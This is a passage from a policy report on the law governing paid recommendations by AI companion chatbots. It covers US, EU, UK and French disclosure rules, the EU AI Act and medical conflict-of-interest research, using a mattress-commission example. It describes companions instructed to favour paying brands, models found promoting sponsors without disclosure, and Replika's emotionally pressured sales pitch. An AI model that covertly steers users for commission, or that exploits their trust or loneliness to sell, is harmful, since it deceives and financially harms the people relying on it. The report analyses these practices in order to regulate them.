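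Reporting findings is safer for the operator, because a chatbot can read thousands of reviews and accurately report that buyers with back pain rated the mattress highly. The standard is higher if the operator presents the companion as an expert, for instance by calling it a sleep coach. Expert endorsers must examine or test a product as thoroughly as others with the same expertise would. In one example in the Guides, a manufacturer advertises that a chiropractic association approves its mattress. The association must have had the mattress evaluated by a recognised expert or applied its existing standards for mattresses in general. In another example, a doctor's claim about a cholesterol drug is probably deceptive because the doctor relied on letters from satisfied customers. An AI sleep coach that relied on customer reviews to promise relief from insomnia would have much the same problem.

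The rules are hardest to apply to opinions. On a strict reading, a chatbot has no honest opinion, so every paid endorsement in its own voice is deceptive. The Guides treat fake customer reviews similarly. Such a review counts as an endorsement, and it is deceptive partly because no real endorser holds the opinion in it. AI companions could therefore come within the rules through the phrase "appear to be" but then fail the honesty requirement.

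A looser reading would treat the companion's opinion as whatever it would recommend without the commission. The endorsement would be honest if the companion would have suggested the same mattress to the same user anyway. An auditor with enough access could test this. The FTC hasn't adopted either reading. The looser one seems more workable, because the strict one would prohibit even a recommendation that the commission hadn't changed.

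### When payment determines the ranking

Under the endorsement rules, disclosing a payment doesn't always keep a recommendation from being deceptive. In one FTC example, a website ranks wireless headphones and accepts money from manufacturers for higher positions. The rankings are deceptive whether or not the site claims to be independent, and disclosing the payments would be inadequate "because the payments actually determine the headphones' relative rankings." If the site earns commissions through its links but doesn't sell positions, a clear disclosure is enough.

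The same distinction applies to reviews. A manufacturer that pays customers $20 each for positive reviews deceives readers even if every review mentions the money, because the payment depends on praise. If reviewers are free to be negative and know they won't be penalized for it, disclosure is appropriate.

For a companion chatbot, it matters whether the mattress maker's 8% commission affects which mattress the model recommends. An operator that adds a commission link only after the model has chosen resembles the honest headphone site. If the operator tells the model to prefer the paying brand, it resembles the site that sells positions, and a disclosure label may not be enough. A paid instruction usually falls between these cases, since it might raise the chance of a recommendation from 40% to 50% without guaranteeing one. The FTC's related example on headphones favours the stricter view,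 since it also treats a ranking method as misleading if it places sellers higher because of their relationship with the site.

An operator could reply that a ranking implies a claim about merit, while a companion that suggests one mattress hasn't ranked anything. That objection is reasonable when the companion mentions the mattress in passing, but much weaker when the user has asked which mattress would be best.

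The agency's position on search results and native advertising (ads that resemble the material around them) relies more on separating ads from other content. In *The Luring Test*, a May 2023 post, FTC staff wrote that ads should always be clearly identifiable as ads, and that search results and generative AI output should clearly distinguish organic content from paid content. They added that people should know if an AI product is steering them to a website, service or product because of a commercial relationship. An ad box under an answer can separate the ad from the answer, but if a payment has shaped the answer itself, no part of the answer is organic.

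### Who is liable

The mattress maker is liable for misleading or unsupported claims made through its endorsers and for failing to disclose its connection to them, sometimes even when the endorser isn't liable. The FTC expects advertisers to tell endorsers what the law requires, monitor what they say and correct problems. Doing this reduces the risk of enforcement but doesn't eliminate it.

A companion is much harder to monitor than an influencer. A manufacturer can read an influencer's public posts, but it can't ordinarily read private conversations, and the chatbot may word the pitch differently for every user. In one FTC example, an influencer hired to review a body lotion decides on her own to say that it cures eczema. If the manufacturer has no evidence for that claim, it is liable whether or not the influencer is. A companion that improvised a promise to cure insomnia could put the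 mattress maker in the same position.

The operator has the most direct responsibility because it receives the commission, writes the instructions and controls what appears on the screen. The FTC could treat it as the endorser, or as an intermediary similar to an advertising agency. Intermediaries may be liable if they spread claims that they know or should know are deceptive, or if they direct endorsers who fail to disclose their connection to the seller.

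Some operators rent their model from another company, and the Guides don't mention model developers. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model and knows nothing about the mattress arrangement is probably too remote to be liable. One that trains a model to favour sponsors looks more like an advertising agency. In published tests, some models failed to disclose a sponsorship nearly every time they promoted the sponsor. A developer that sold such a model for shopping would fall between these two cases, and might struggle to argue that it couldn't have known.

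### Warnings about trust

The 2023 FTC staff post addressed manipulation as well as labels. Staff wrote that people may trust chatbots too readily because machines seem impartial and because features such as personal pronouns and emojis make chatbots seem human. Users could easily come to think a chatbot understands them and is on their side. Staff called this "unearned human trust" and warned companies against using it to steer people, unfairly or deceptively, into harmful decisions about health, money, education, housing or work. They thought manipulation could be illegal when it led people to act against their own goals.

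That description fits the mattress case closely, but the post has limited legal weight. It gives the views of staff under an earlier Commission and never bound the agency, though it was still online in November 2025. The tests it relies on come from Section 5, so they would still apply if the post were deleted.

The present Commission supports the July 2026 proposal, although its subject is different. The FTC (2026) aimed it at companies that distort their systems' answers to serve undisclosed "ideological objectives," and at state laws that it believes require this. The FTC argues that companies market AI systems as giving the best answer they can, so a company that secretly pursues another objective deceives its customers. The law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* points out that under this theory the company's reasons don't matter, so a profit motive counts the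 same as political pressure. The theory would therefore seem to cover an undisclosed commission on a recommendation.

In its proposal, the FTC also argues that consumers have learned to trust AI systems in areas that include health, finance and personal relationships, according to the law firm Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws*. The proposal cites a finding that people accept AI output without further fact checking more than 90% of the time. PPC Land traces this figure to a Forbes column about research by the AI company Anthropic. The figure may well be right, but the proposal cites it third-hand, and people who don't check an answer don't always trust it, since many answers aren't worth checking.

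The theory is also harder to apply to shopping than to facts, because a company may suppress the correct answer to a historical question, but there is seldom a single correct product to recommend. The FTC would have to show what the companion would have recommended without a commission, or rely on the operator's advertising, such as a promise that the companion always puts the user first. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC had apparently not issued a final version by early December.

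### Deception and unfairness

Disclosure can cure the deception if the only problem is that the user doesn't know about the commission. It can't correct false claims about the mattress, and it may not be enough when the payment has determined the recommendation. The FTC's ban on unfair practices could apply even to an operator whose notice is prominent and accurate, if users follow the companion's advice regardless.

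The unfairness test has three parts, and the FTC would meet two of them in the following invented example. Suppose 10,000 users buy the $1,500 mattress on the companion's advice, and 4,000 of them wouldn't have bought it if the operator earned no commission. If the mattress is worth only $900 to each of those 4,000, they lose $2.4 million between them, which is a substantial injury. The operator collects $1.2 million in commission on all 10,000 sales. Even if it passed every dollar on to users through cheaper subscriptions, that benefit would be only half the injury.

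The remaining part is whether users could reasonably have avoided the loss, and a good disclosure helps the operator most here. The operator would argue that users saw the notice, could have compared other mattresses and chose to buy anyway. The FTC would have to answer that relational trust kept many of them from using the notice. It would need evidence that people attached to a companion fail to discount its paid advice even when they understand it is paid.

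Existing cases may not support this argument much. The FTC staff post refers to actions against companies whose designs tricked people into harmful choices about financial offers, in-game purchases and cancelling services. A companion that openly earns a commission is harder to describe as a trick. The argument would be stronger if the operator had deliberately used the user's bond with the companion, for example by having it seem hurt when the user hesitated, or by timing the suggestion for when the user felt especially low.

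### Enforcement as of December 2026

The FTC appears never to have brought a case over an AI system's undisclosed paid recommendations. Its closest inquiry began in September 2025, when it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. The agency said such chatbots generally communicate like a friend or confidant, which may lead users to trust them. It asked how the companies make money from user engagement and how they use disclosures and advertising to inform users and parents about risks. But the inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, and the FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

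The FTC's 2026 investigation of AI companies focuses on safety rather than endorsements. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Paid recommendations don't feature in either account, although the FTC could pursue them under the same statute.

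The FTC's completed AI cases mostly concern what companies claimed about their products. The FTC acted against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a human lawyer, and against Air AI for claims about what its customer service system could do. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI-powered marketing service called Active Listening (FTC, 2026). The customers in that case were buying advertising services, so it has little bearing on people who receive recommendations from a chatbot.

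In December 2025 the agency also set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company. PPC Land reports that the July proposal cites this decision as evidence that the FTC is careful not to burden innovation. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the agency's priorities to follow the president's more closely now that the president can remove commissioners at will, which could make its approach less consistent over time. A mattress maker and an operator planning a commission today would have detailed guidance on influencers and a 2023 staff post on chatbots, but no decided case about an arrangement like theirs.

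## Influencer disclosure law in Britain and the European Union

European consumer law treats hidden payment for a recommendation as deception, much as US law does, but it also lists some kinds of hidden advertising as unfair in all circumstances. Regulators who find one of these don't have to prove that it affected anyone's decision. Lawmakers wrote the list with magazines and shops in mind, and authorities later applied it to influencers. Applying it to a companion chatbot requires a somewhat broader interpretation.

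### The EU's list of banned practices

The main EU law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It bans using editorial content in the media to promote a product when a trader has paid for the promotion and the content doesn't make this clear. It also bans posing as a consumer or falsely creating the impression that a trader isn't acting for business purposes.

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that anything of monetary value can count as payment if it has a definite link to the published content. The case concerned a German fashion retailer that had given a magazine free photographs for a feature on a shopping event. The 8% commission on the mattress would easily qualify as payment.

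An AI companion's suggestion may not count as "editorial content in the media". The European Commission's guidance extends that phrase to some influencer posts, but those are public, while a companion writes to one person. The ban on hiding a business purpose may fit better, since a suggestion that seems to come from a friend doesn't sound commercial, though the operator would reply that everyone knows a company runs the app.

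A regulator could avoid both arguments by relying on the directive's general rule on misleading omissions. A trader breaks this rule by not disclosing a practice's commercial intent when the context doesn't make it apparent and the omission is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The rule applies in any medium, including a private chat. The operator would therefore very probably have to disclose that the mattress suggestion is commercial, but the regulator would have to show that the omission was likely to affect the user's decision.

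A 2019 amendment to EU law added paid search results to the list. A trader who answers a consumer's search query must clearly disclose any advertisement and any payment for a higher ranking. This might cover an AI companion that the user has asked to find a mattress, but probably not one that recommends a mattress unprompted. The EU rule prohibits paid rankings only when the trader hides the payment, so it is more lenient than the FTC's position that disclosure can't make a ranking determined by payment acceptable.

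Disclosure matters less under the directive's ban on aggressive practices. One of these is undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, recounts the researcher Claire Boine's test of Replika, which she had set to friendship mode. The chatbot wrote that it missed her and offered a selfie. The app then displayed a blurred, sexually suggestive picture and invited her to buy a subscription to see it clearly. An "advertisement" label on the picture would have identified the sales pitch without removing the emotional pressure.

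Figueroa considers unfair-practices law well suited to AI companions because it covers the setting of a commercial message as well as its content. That seems right, but a regulator would still have to show that the operator held a position of power and used it to apply pressure. A single friendly suggestion about a mattress might not be enough to show this.

### Labels on online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 has more detailed rules on labels. An online platform must mark each ad as an ad, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and let users easily find the main reasons they are seeing it. The platform must also give users a way to declare that what they post is commercial.

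The mattress buyer would learn much more under these rules than from the word "Sponsored". But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, and a private conversation with a companion isn't disseminated to the public. A chatbot that lets users publish their characters or chats might be a platform in that respect, but the ad rules would still be hard to apply to its private conversations.

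The older E-Commerce Directive of 2000 partly fills the gap. It requires that commercial messages in online services, and the person or company on whose behalf they are made, be clearly identifiable. The operator would have to mark the suggestion as commercial and identify the mattress maker, but wouldn't have to explain why the companion made it to this user or at this moment.

### Payment and control in Britain

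Britain kept the EU's list of banned practices after leaving the union. The list is now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair practices took effect in April 2025. The biggest change is that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

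Britain also has an advertising code, which the industry writes and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces. The ASA can't impose fines, but it publishes its rulings and names influencers who repeatedly break the rules. The code requires ads to be obviously identifiable as ads. An influencer's post generally counts as an ad if the brand has paid for it and had some control over its content.

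Payment includes money, free products, trips and loans of goods. Even limited control counts, such as requiring a particular phrase, setting the number of posts or approving them before publication. If a brand sends an influencer a free dress with no conditions, it has paid without taking control, so the post is usually outside the code. The influencer should still disclose the gift, because the CMA applies consumer law even to payments without conditions.

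The ASA treats content with affiliate links as advertising because the person posting it earns money from the sales and is in effect marketing the product. An operator on commission from the mattress maker is in much the same position, even if the maker never sees what the companion writes and so seems to lack control over it. If the maker also negotiated an instruction to favour its brand, that would look like control in the ordinary sense.

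The operator's promotion of its own premium plan is awkward under the US endorsement rules but simpler in Britain. The operator is advertising its own product in a space it controls, however friendly the companion sounds, and should make the advertising obvious.

### France's bans on promoting certain products

France went further in June 2023 with a law that combined labelling rules with bans. Two members of parliament from different parties had proposed it after scandals in which followers lost money on trading schemes or were injured by cosmetic injections from unqualified people. Earlier enforcement had been fairly mild. In 2021, a reality television star paid a €20,000 fine for promoting an online trading service on Snapchat without disclosing that the promotion was paid.

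The law required influencers to label paid posts "advertising" or "commercial collaboration". It also restricted what they could promote at all:

| Product or service | Rule for influencers | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic surgery and procedures | Banned | Injury, especially to young followers |
| Products or methods presented as alternatives to medical treatment | Banned | People abandoning effective treatment |
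| Nicotine products, such as pouches | Banned | Addiction |
| Certain high-risk financial contracts and unauthorised crypto services | Banned | Large losses and fraud |
| Subscriptions to sports betting tips | Banned | Gambling losses |
| Gambling | Allowed only where the platform can exclude under-18s, and with a warning | Gambling by minors |

Breaking the bans can lead to two years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The brand and the influencer can also be jointly liable for harm their contract causes to others.

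A disclosure label leaves followers to judge the product, which works poorly when the danger is hard to see and the audience is young and admires the influencer. It wouldn't have revealed that a cosmetic injector was unqualified. The bans don't depend on followers' judgement, but they also stop influencers from giving a fair account of a competent surgeon.

The European Commission objected that parts of the French law conflicted with EU rules limiting what a member state can require of online services based in another. France amended the law by ordinance in November 2024. Influencers may now use an equivalent label instead of the two set phrases, and the law applies to influencers based elsewhere in the EU only in limited circumstances. The product bans remain. A later decree required written contracts, from January 2026, for deals worth at least €1,000.

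Mattresses aren't on the French list, but promoting one as a substitute for insomnia treatment could fall under the ban on medical alternatives. The larger obstacle to applying the law to an AI companion is that it defines influencers as people or companies that use their reputation with an audience to promote things to the public. A companion has a private relationship with each user, so its operator could argue that the definition excludes it, even though users may trust it more than they trust any influencer.

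### How often influencers comply

Compliance with disclosure rules is poor. In a sweep whose results were published in February 2024, the European Commission and consumer authorities in 22 member states, Norway and Iceland checked the posts of 576 influencers. Of these, 97% posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it as advertising. Some 38% didn't use the platforms' own labels, such as "paid partnership", and many used vaguer wording instead.

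The 20% figure counts influencers who disclosed systematically, so it excludes even someone who labelled nine ads out of ten. The share of ads left unlabelled could therefore be lower than 80%. The authorities also chose which influencers to check, so the results may not represent the whole industry. However, 40% of the influencers promoted their own products, and most of those failed to disclose this consistently, which is discouraging for the premium plan.

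British audits measure compliance by ad rather than by influencer. In September 2020, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) reviewed more than 24,000 Instagram Stories by 122 influencers over three weeks. Nearly a quarter were advertising, and only 35% of those were clearly labelled. In a 2025 review of more than 50,000 Instagram and TikTok posts from about 500 accounts, the ASA found adequate labels on 57% of likely ads. This suggests that labelling has improved, but the second review covered different content and added TikTok, so part of the increase may come from the change in method.

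### Whether AI operators would comply better

Influencers fail to disclose partly because there are too many of them for regulators to watch, and a missing label on one post rarely leads to a penalty. Many also work alone, without a lawyer, and only 36% of those in the Commission's sweep were registered as traders in their own countries. But inexperience can't be the whole explanation, since the sweep included 82 influencers with more than a million followers.

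A large AI operator has lawyers, knows which brands pay it and can program a label to appear whenever the software adds a commission link. A regulator has to pursue hundreds of influencers separately, but it can correct millions of AI conversations by persuading one operator to change a setting. Fines based on turnover also give a large company more reason to comply.

The Advertising Standards Authority can find suspicious influencer posts because they are public, and it increasingly uses software to search them. It can't search private chats with an AI in the same way, and an instruction to favour a paying company's products may leave nothing suspicious in any single answer. A large AI operator that hid its commissions could therefore be harder to catch than an influencer who didn't disclose a free gift.

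Some AI advertising comes from smaller businesses, including many companion apps and the outside developers who supply shopping tools to the large assistants. These businesses may well comply with disclosure rules about as badly as influencers do. Few ads on open tool servers, for instance, carry an explicit sponsored label. For the few largest operators, inspecting their contracts and systems is likely to work better than sampling their output.

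### What the EU AI Act adds

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required an AI-identity notice, a statement that the user is talking to an AI system. Article 50 places this duty on providers of systems that interact directly with people, unless the AI's identity would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The notice must come by the first interaction, which for the mattress buyer was eight months ago.

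The notice also tells this user only what they already know, that the companion is an AI system. They don't know about the commission. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, point out that the EU already requires more of political advertisers, who must name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, explain how they selected them. Those rules don't govern chatbots.

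Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative systems whether or not there is a notice. For the ban to apply, a regulator must establish several things:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
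- The person makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

An undisclosed commission might count as deceptive under the EU AI Act, but the required harm would be hard to prove. Overpaying by $600 for a mattress is a serious loss for many people, but it may not be "significant" under a law written for much worse cases. Months of paid suggestions could support a stronger claim. The Act's recitals also state that ordinary advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

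A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. Loneliness isn't on the list, though a regulator could try to treat severe isolation as a social situation. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, observes that lawmakers didn't design Article 5 with relationships between people and conversational AI in mind. Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but the ban's conditions make them unlikely for most mattress recommendations.

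### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, a consumer law that would replace the 2005 directive. The proposal keeps the existing list of banned practices and adds rules on influencers, manipulative interfaces and addictive design. It would apply directly in every member state, which would also let the Commission enforce it in some cross-border cases.

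Influencers would have to label each commercial communication "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", almost exactly the phrases France chose. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), brands would have to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencers they use comply. Influencers also couldn't bury the disclosure among hashtags or present a paid promotion as personal experience, according to Ticinonews' *Stretta UE sugli influencer, stop alla pubblicità nascosta* (2026).

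The proposal's limits on products are less far-reaching than France's. In July, *Influencers will be curbed under Michael McGrath's new EU Digital Fairness Act* (McNally, 2026) reported plans to restrict the promotion of plastic surgery, gambling and risky financial products. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the November text bars influencers from promoting dangerous products and products that nobody may lawfully advertise. The second ban does little to restrict products that are risky but legal to advertise.

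The influencer rules may not cover AI companions. The proposal defines influencer marketing as traders using "their popularity among their audience" to promote products for payment. This definition fits a computer-generated celebrity with a million followers quite well but fits the mattress case poorly, since that user buys because of a private bond with the companion and may not care whether anyone else likes it.

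Articles 10 and 12 of the proposal fit better. Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would cover apps that aren't platforms, closing the gap in the Digital Services Act. Article 12 would prohibit using sensitive data, including health data, to target ads through profiling. If the operator used eight months of conversations about insomnia to choose who hears about the mattress, that could be its most serious legal problem, and labelling the ad wouldn't solve it. An ad based only on the user's latest question would be easier to defend.

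According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 of the proposal doesn't include it. The proposal changes the general test of vulnerability by adding any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Long-term insomnia might qualify, but ordinary tiredness or loneliness probably wouldn't. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), however, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that exhaustion, distress and loneliness can all change how people respond to commercial pressure.

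Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* reported that a leaked draft contained rules for AI shopping agents and for AI chatbots, particularly those that simulate personal relationships. Article 17 of the published text lists certain AI interactions among the features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises the remedy, which is largely an off switch. The Commission had considered turning such features off by default but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models. A user who values a companion chatbot's warmth has little reason to use the switch, and using it wouldn't reveal a commission paid for the chatbot's recommendations.

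A separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, would go further for minors. Roeingh reports that providers of AI companions accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and that this duty would also cover some general-purpose chatbots. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

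Neither proposal was law in early December 2026. When the Digital Fairness Act appeared, the European Parliament and the member states' governments had yet to take positions on it. Its rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force, so even if Parliament and the governments adopted it within a year, an operator wouldn't have to follow it until about the end of 2028.

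## Medical conflict-of-interest rules and tests of disclosure

Patients confide in their doctors, usually can't check their advice, and often follow it out of trust. Drug and device companies pay many of those doctors. This makes medicine a closer parallel to the mattress case than influencer marketing is. Researchers have also studied medicine's conflicts of interest for longer. US law requires these companies to disclose most payments to doctors and bans some payments.

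### The Open Payments database

Open Payments is a public database of what drug and device makers pay doctors, other practitioners and teaching hospitals. Congress required it in 2010 through the Physician Payments Sunshine Act. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main federal health insurance programmes, collects the data and must publish them by 30 June each year, according to CMS's *Law and Policy*. The penalty for failing to report is $1,000 to $10,000 per payment, before adjustment for inflation, according to the National Law Review.

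The reporting threshold is low. CMS's *Data Collection* lists the 2026 threshold as $13.82 for a single payment, but companies must also report smaller payments if their total for one recipient exceeds $138.13 over the year. A company that bought a doctor ten $13 lunches that year would report none of them, but an eleventh would require it to report them all.

For 2025, CMS published 17.07 million records totaling $14.67 billion. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* (2026) divides that total into $9.50 billion for research, $1.25 billion in ownership and investment interests, and $3.92 billion in general payments, which include meals and consulting fees. The records cover about 668,000 doctors.

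Patients have to look up the payments themselves, and few seem to. In a national survey, 65% of respondents had recently seen a doctor who took industry money, but only 5% knew whether their own doctor did (Pham-Kanter and colleagues, *Public Awareness of and Contact With Physicians Who Receive Industry Payments*, 2017).

### Payments that US medicine restricts

The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully pay or accept anything of value in return for referring patients, or for ordering or recommending something that a federal health programme pays for. The penalty is up to ten years in prison, and disclosing the payment is no defence. A device maker may pay a surgeon a fixed fee at market rates for real consulting work, but it may not pay the surgeon $120 for each implant used. If disclosure were the only rule, the surgeon could take the $120, tell the patient and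 still choose the implant for the money. The taxpayers who cover the bill wouldn't see the disclosure. The statute covers only federally funded care, so it doesn't apply to a mattress that someone buys with their own money.

The Stark law generally bars doctors from referring Medicare patients for certain services, such as laboratory tests and scans, to a business with which they or a close relative have a financial relationship. If the arrangement doesn't fit one of the law's exceptions, the business can't bill Medicare for those services, even if no one meant to break the law. Disclosure alone would leave doctors with an incentive to order too many scans, and a patient who learns that the doctor part-owns the scanner still can't tell whether they need the scan.

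One exception to the Stark law does rely on disclosure. Doctors who provide MRI, CT or PET scans within their own practice must tell patients in writing that they can go elsewhere and list other suppliers nearby. This is more useful than just stating the conflict, because the patient learns what to do about it. An equivalent notice in the mattress case would list other mattresses or, better, other remedies for poor sleep.

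Rules on gifts are looser, and no federal law specifically bans a drug company from buying a doctor a modest lunch. The industry's voluntary code has ruled out branded pens and mugs since 2009 but allows modest meals alongside a sales presentation. Vermont prohibits most gifts, including meals. Minnesota caps them at $50 a year, and many teaching hospitals set their own limits. A gift limit prevents influence that disclosure would leave in place, because doctors who don't believe a meal could influence them have no reason to correct for it after disclosing it.

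Conflicts of interest matter more in clinical guidelines, since one panel's advice can influence thousands of doctors. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser to the US government, recommended that members with conflicts make up only a minority of a panel and that its chairs have none. Panels aren't legally required to follow this recommendation, and they often fall short of it. A list of payments to panel members at the end of a guideline can't show readers which recommendations the money changed, but a panel with an unconflicted majority has a chance to remove the bias before publication.

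### Whether payments change what doctors prescribe

Doctors who accept even one cheap meal from a drug company tend to prescribe more of the drug it is promoting. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied nearly 280,000 doctors and four brand-name drugs. Meals made up 95% of the payments and were worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had received a single meal had 18% higher odds of prescribing the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin over its alternatives than doctors who had received none. The odds were 52% and 70% higher for the blood pressure drugs olmesartan and nebivolol, and more than twice as high for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Doctors who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the promoted drugs at even higher rates.

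The study found an association but couldn't show that the meals caused the prescriptions. Sales representatives often visit doctors who already like their drug, and those doctors may be the most willing to accept a meal. The data also covered meals from August to December 2013 but prescriptions from the whole year, so some prescriptions came before the meals.

Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, found stronger evidence that payments affect prescribing by following the same doctors over time. Before a payment, doctors' prescribing of the paying firm's drug followed the same trend as that of unpaid colleagues, but it rose in the months afterwards. The paid doctors then prescribed slightly less effective drugs on average, though the difference was probably too small to matter to patients. When a drug's patent expired,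 they switched patients to generic versions as quickly as other doctors did.

Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017) studied 19 teaching hospitals that had restricted sales visits. The promoted drugs' market share, which had averaged 19.3%, fell by 1.67 percentage points (about 9%) compared with their use by similar doctors elsewhere. The hospitals chose their own policies, so this wasn't a randomized experiment either, but the result fits well with that of Carey and her colleagues.

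Payments therefore probably do change prescribing, though by less than one might infer from comparing doctors who received meals with those who didn't. A lunch is also a weaker incentive than the commission on the mattress, because the doctor gets the lunch whatever they prescribe.

### What happened when payments became public

Disclosure laws have had mixed effects on doctors and companies. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) summarises a study which found that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Disclosure may not explain the whole reduction, because the law also restricted gifts, and prescriptions fell even for generic drugs, which companies have little reason to promote. The paper also cites research which found that the federal database had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay more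 money to fewer doctors.

The size of the payment may explain part of this. Another study that Deck and Tracy cite found that in states requiring public posting, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. A doctor gives up little by refusing a few lunches, but may accept some embarrassment to keep a large consulting contract.

Public reporting may also have damaged trust in doctors who took no money. After the database opened, Americans' trust in their own doctors declined whether or not those doctors had received payments, possibly because news coverage focused on the few who received very large sums. But the wider evidence is mixed, and some studies have found that patients have more trust in doctors who disclose their ties to industry.

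Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, tested a more direct approach, telling patients about industry ties before they saw the doctor. Their randomized field experiment involved 1,903 outpatients at a large US academic hospital in 2015 and 2016. All had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year, and some received a written disclosure beforehand. The trial's registration, Cleveland Clinic's *Physician Disclosures in the Real World of Conflicting Interests*, lists four versions of the letter, which described the possible benefits of industry ties, the risks, both or neither.

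The letters significantly improved patients' knowledge of the payments, but had no significant effect on whether they kept their appointments or on how much they trusted the doctor or the hospital. Patients may have reasonably decided that the payments didn't matter, or they may have trusted the doctor too much to reconsider, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. It also didn't test patients' responses to a doctor recommending a paying company's drug, which would be closer to the mattress case. Still, it is evidence from real patients that people can understand a disclosure without changing how much they trust the adviser.

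Experts don't always discount conflicted research accurately. *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, from The Incidental Economist, discusses a 2012 experiment in which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were much less willing to prescribe a drug if industry had funded its trial than if the US government had. However, they discounted rigorous industry-funded trials about as much as weak ones.

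### The coin-jar experiment

Disclosure can also make the advice itself worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for more accurate estimates. Advisers could examine the jar closely, and each sent an estimator a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, and the researchers disclosed that incentive to only some of the estimators.

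| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggested figures by about $4. The estimators became more sceptical and subtracted roughly $3 more from them, but their estimates still ended up about $1 higher than if nobody had warned them. They earned less than the unwarned estimators, and their advisers earned more.

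The researchers proposed two reasons for the exaggeration, and *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later examined both. The first is strategic, since an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice can inflate it to compensate. The second is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to exaggerate because the listener has been warned and misleading them may cause less guilt.

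Listeners discount too little partly because they can't tell from a disclosure how large the bias is. They also find it hard to ignore a figure they have already heard. People tend to start from that figure and usually adjust too little. Don Moore, one of the researchers, says in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that people have great difficulty working out what a disclosed conflict means. He concludes that policy should focus more on eliminating conflicts.

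The 2011 paper found one remedy for weak discounting, which was to show people biased and unbiased advice side by side. This would be expensive with doctors, since it means paying for a second opinion. It could be fairly cheap with an AI companion if the operator can run the same conversation without the instruction to favour the mattress maker and display both answers. But the operator would have a reason not to do this voluntarily, since it could make the paid recommendation less effective.

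The coin-jar estimators dealt with strangers over small sums and couldn't switch advisers. Deck and Tracy ran a version in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition probably protects the mattress buyer much less. Someone attached to one companion is unlikely to shop around for another, and after buying the mattress they will never learn how well they would have slept if they had given up coffee instead.

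### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

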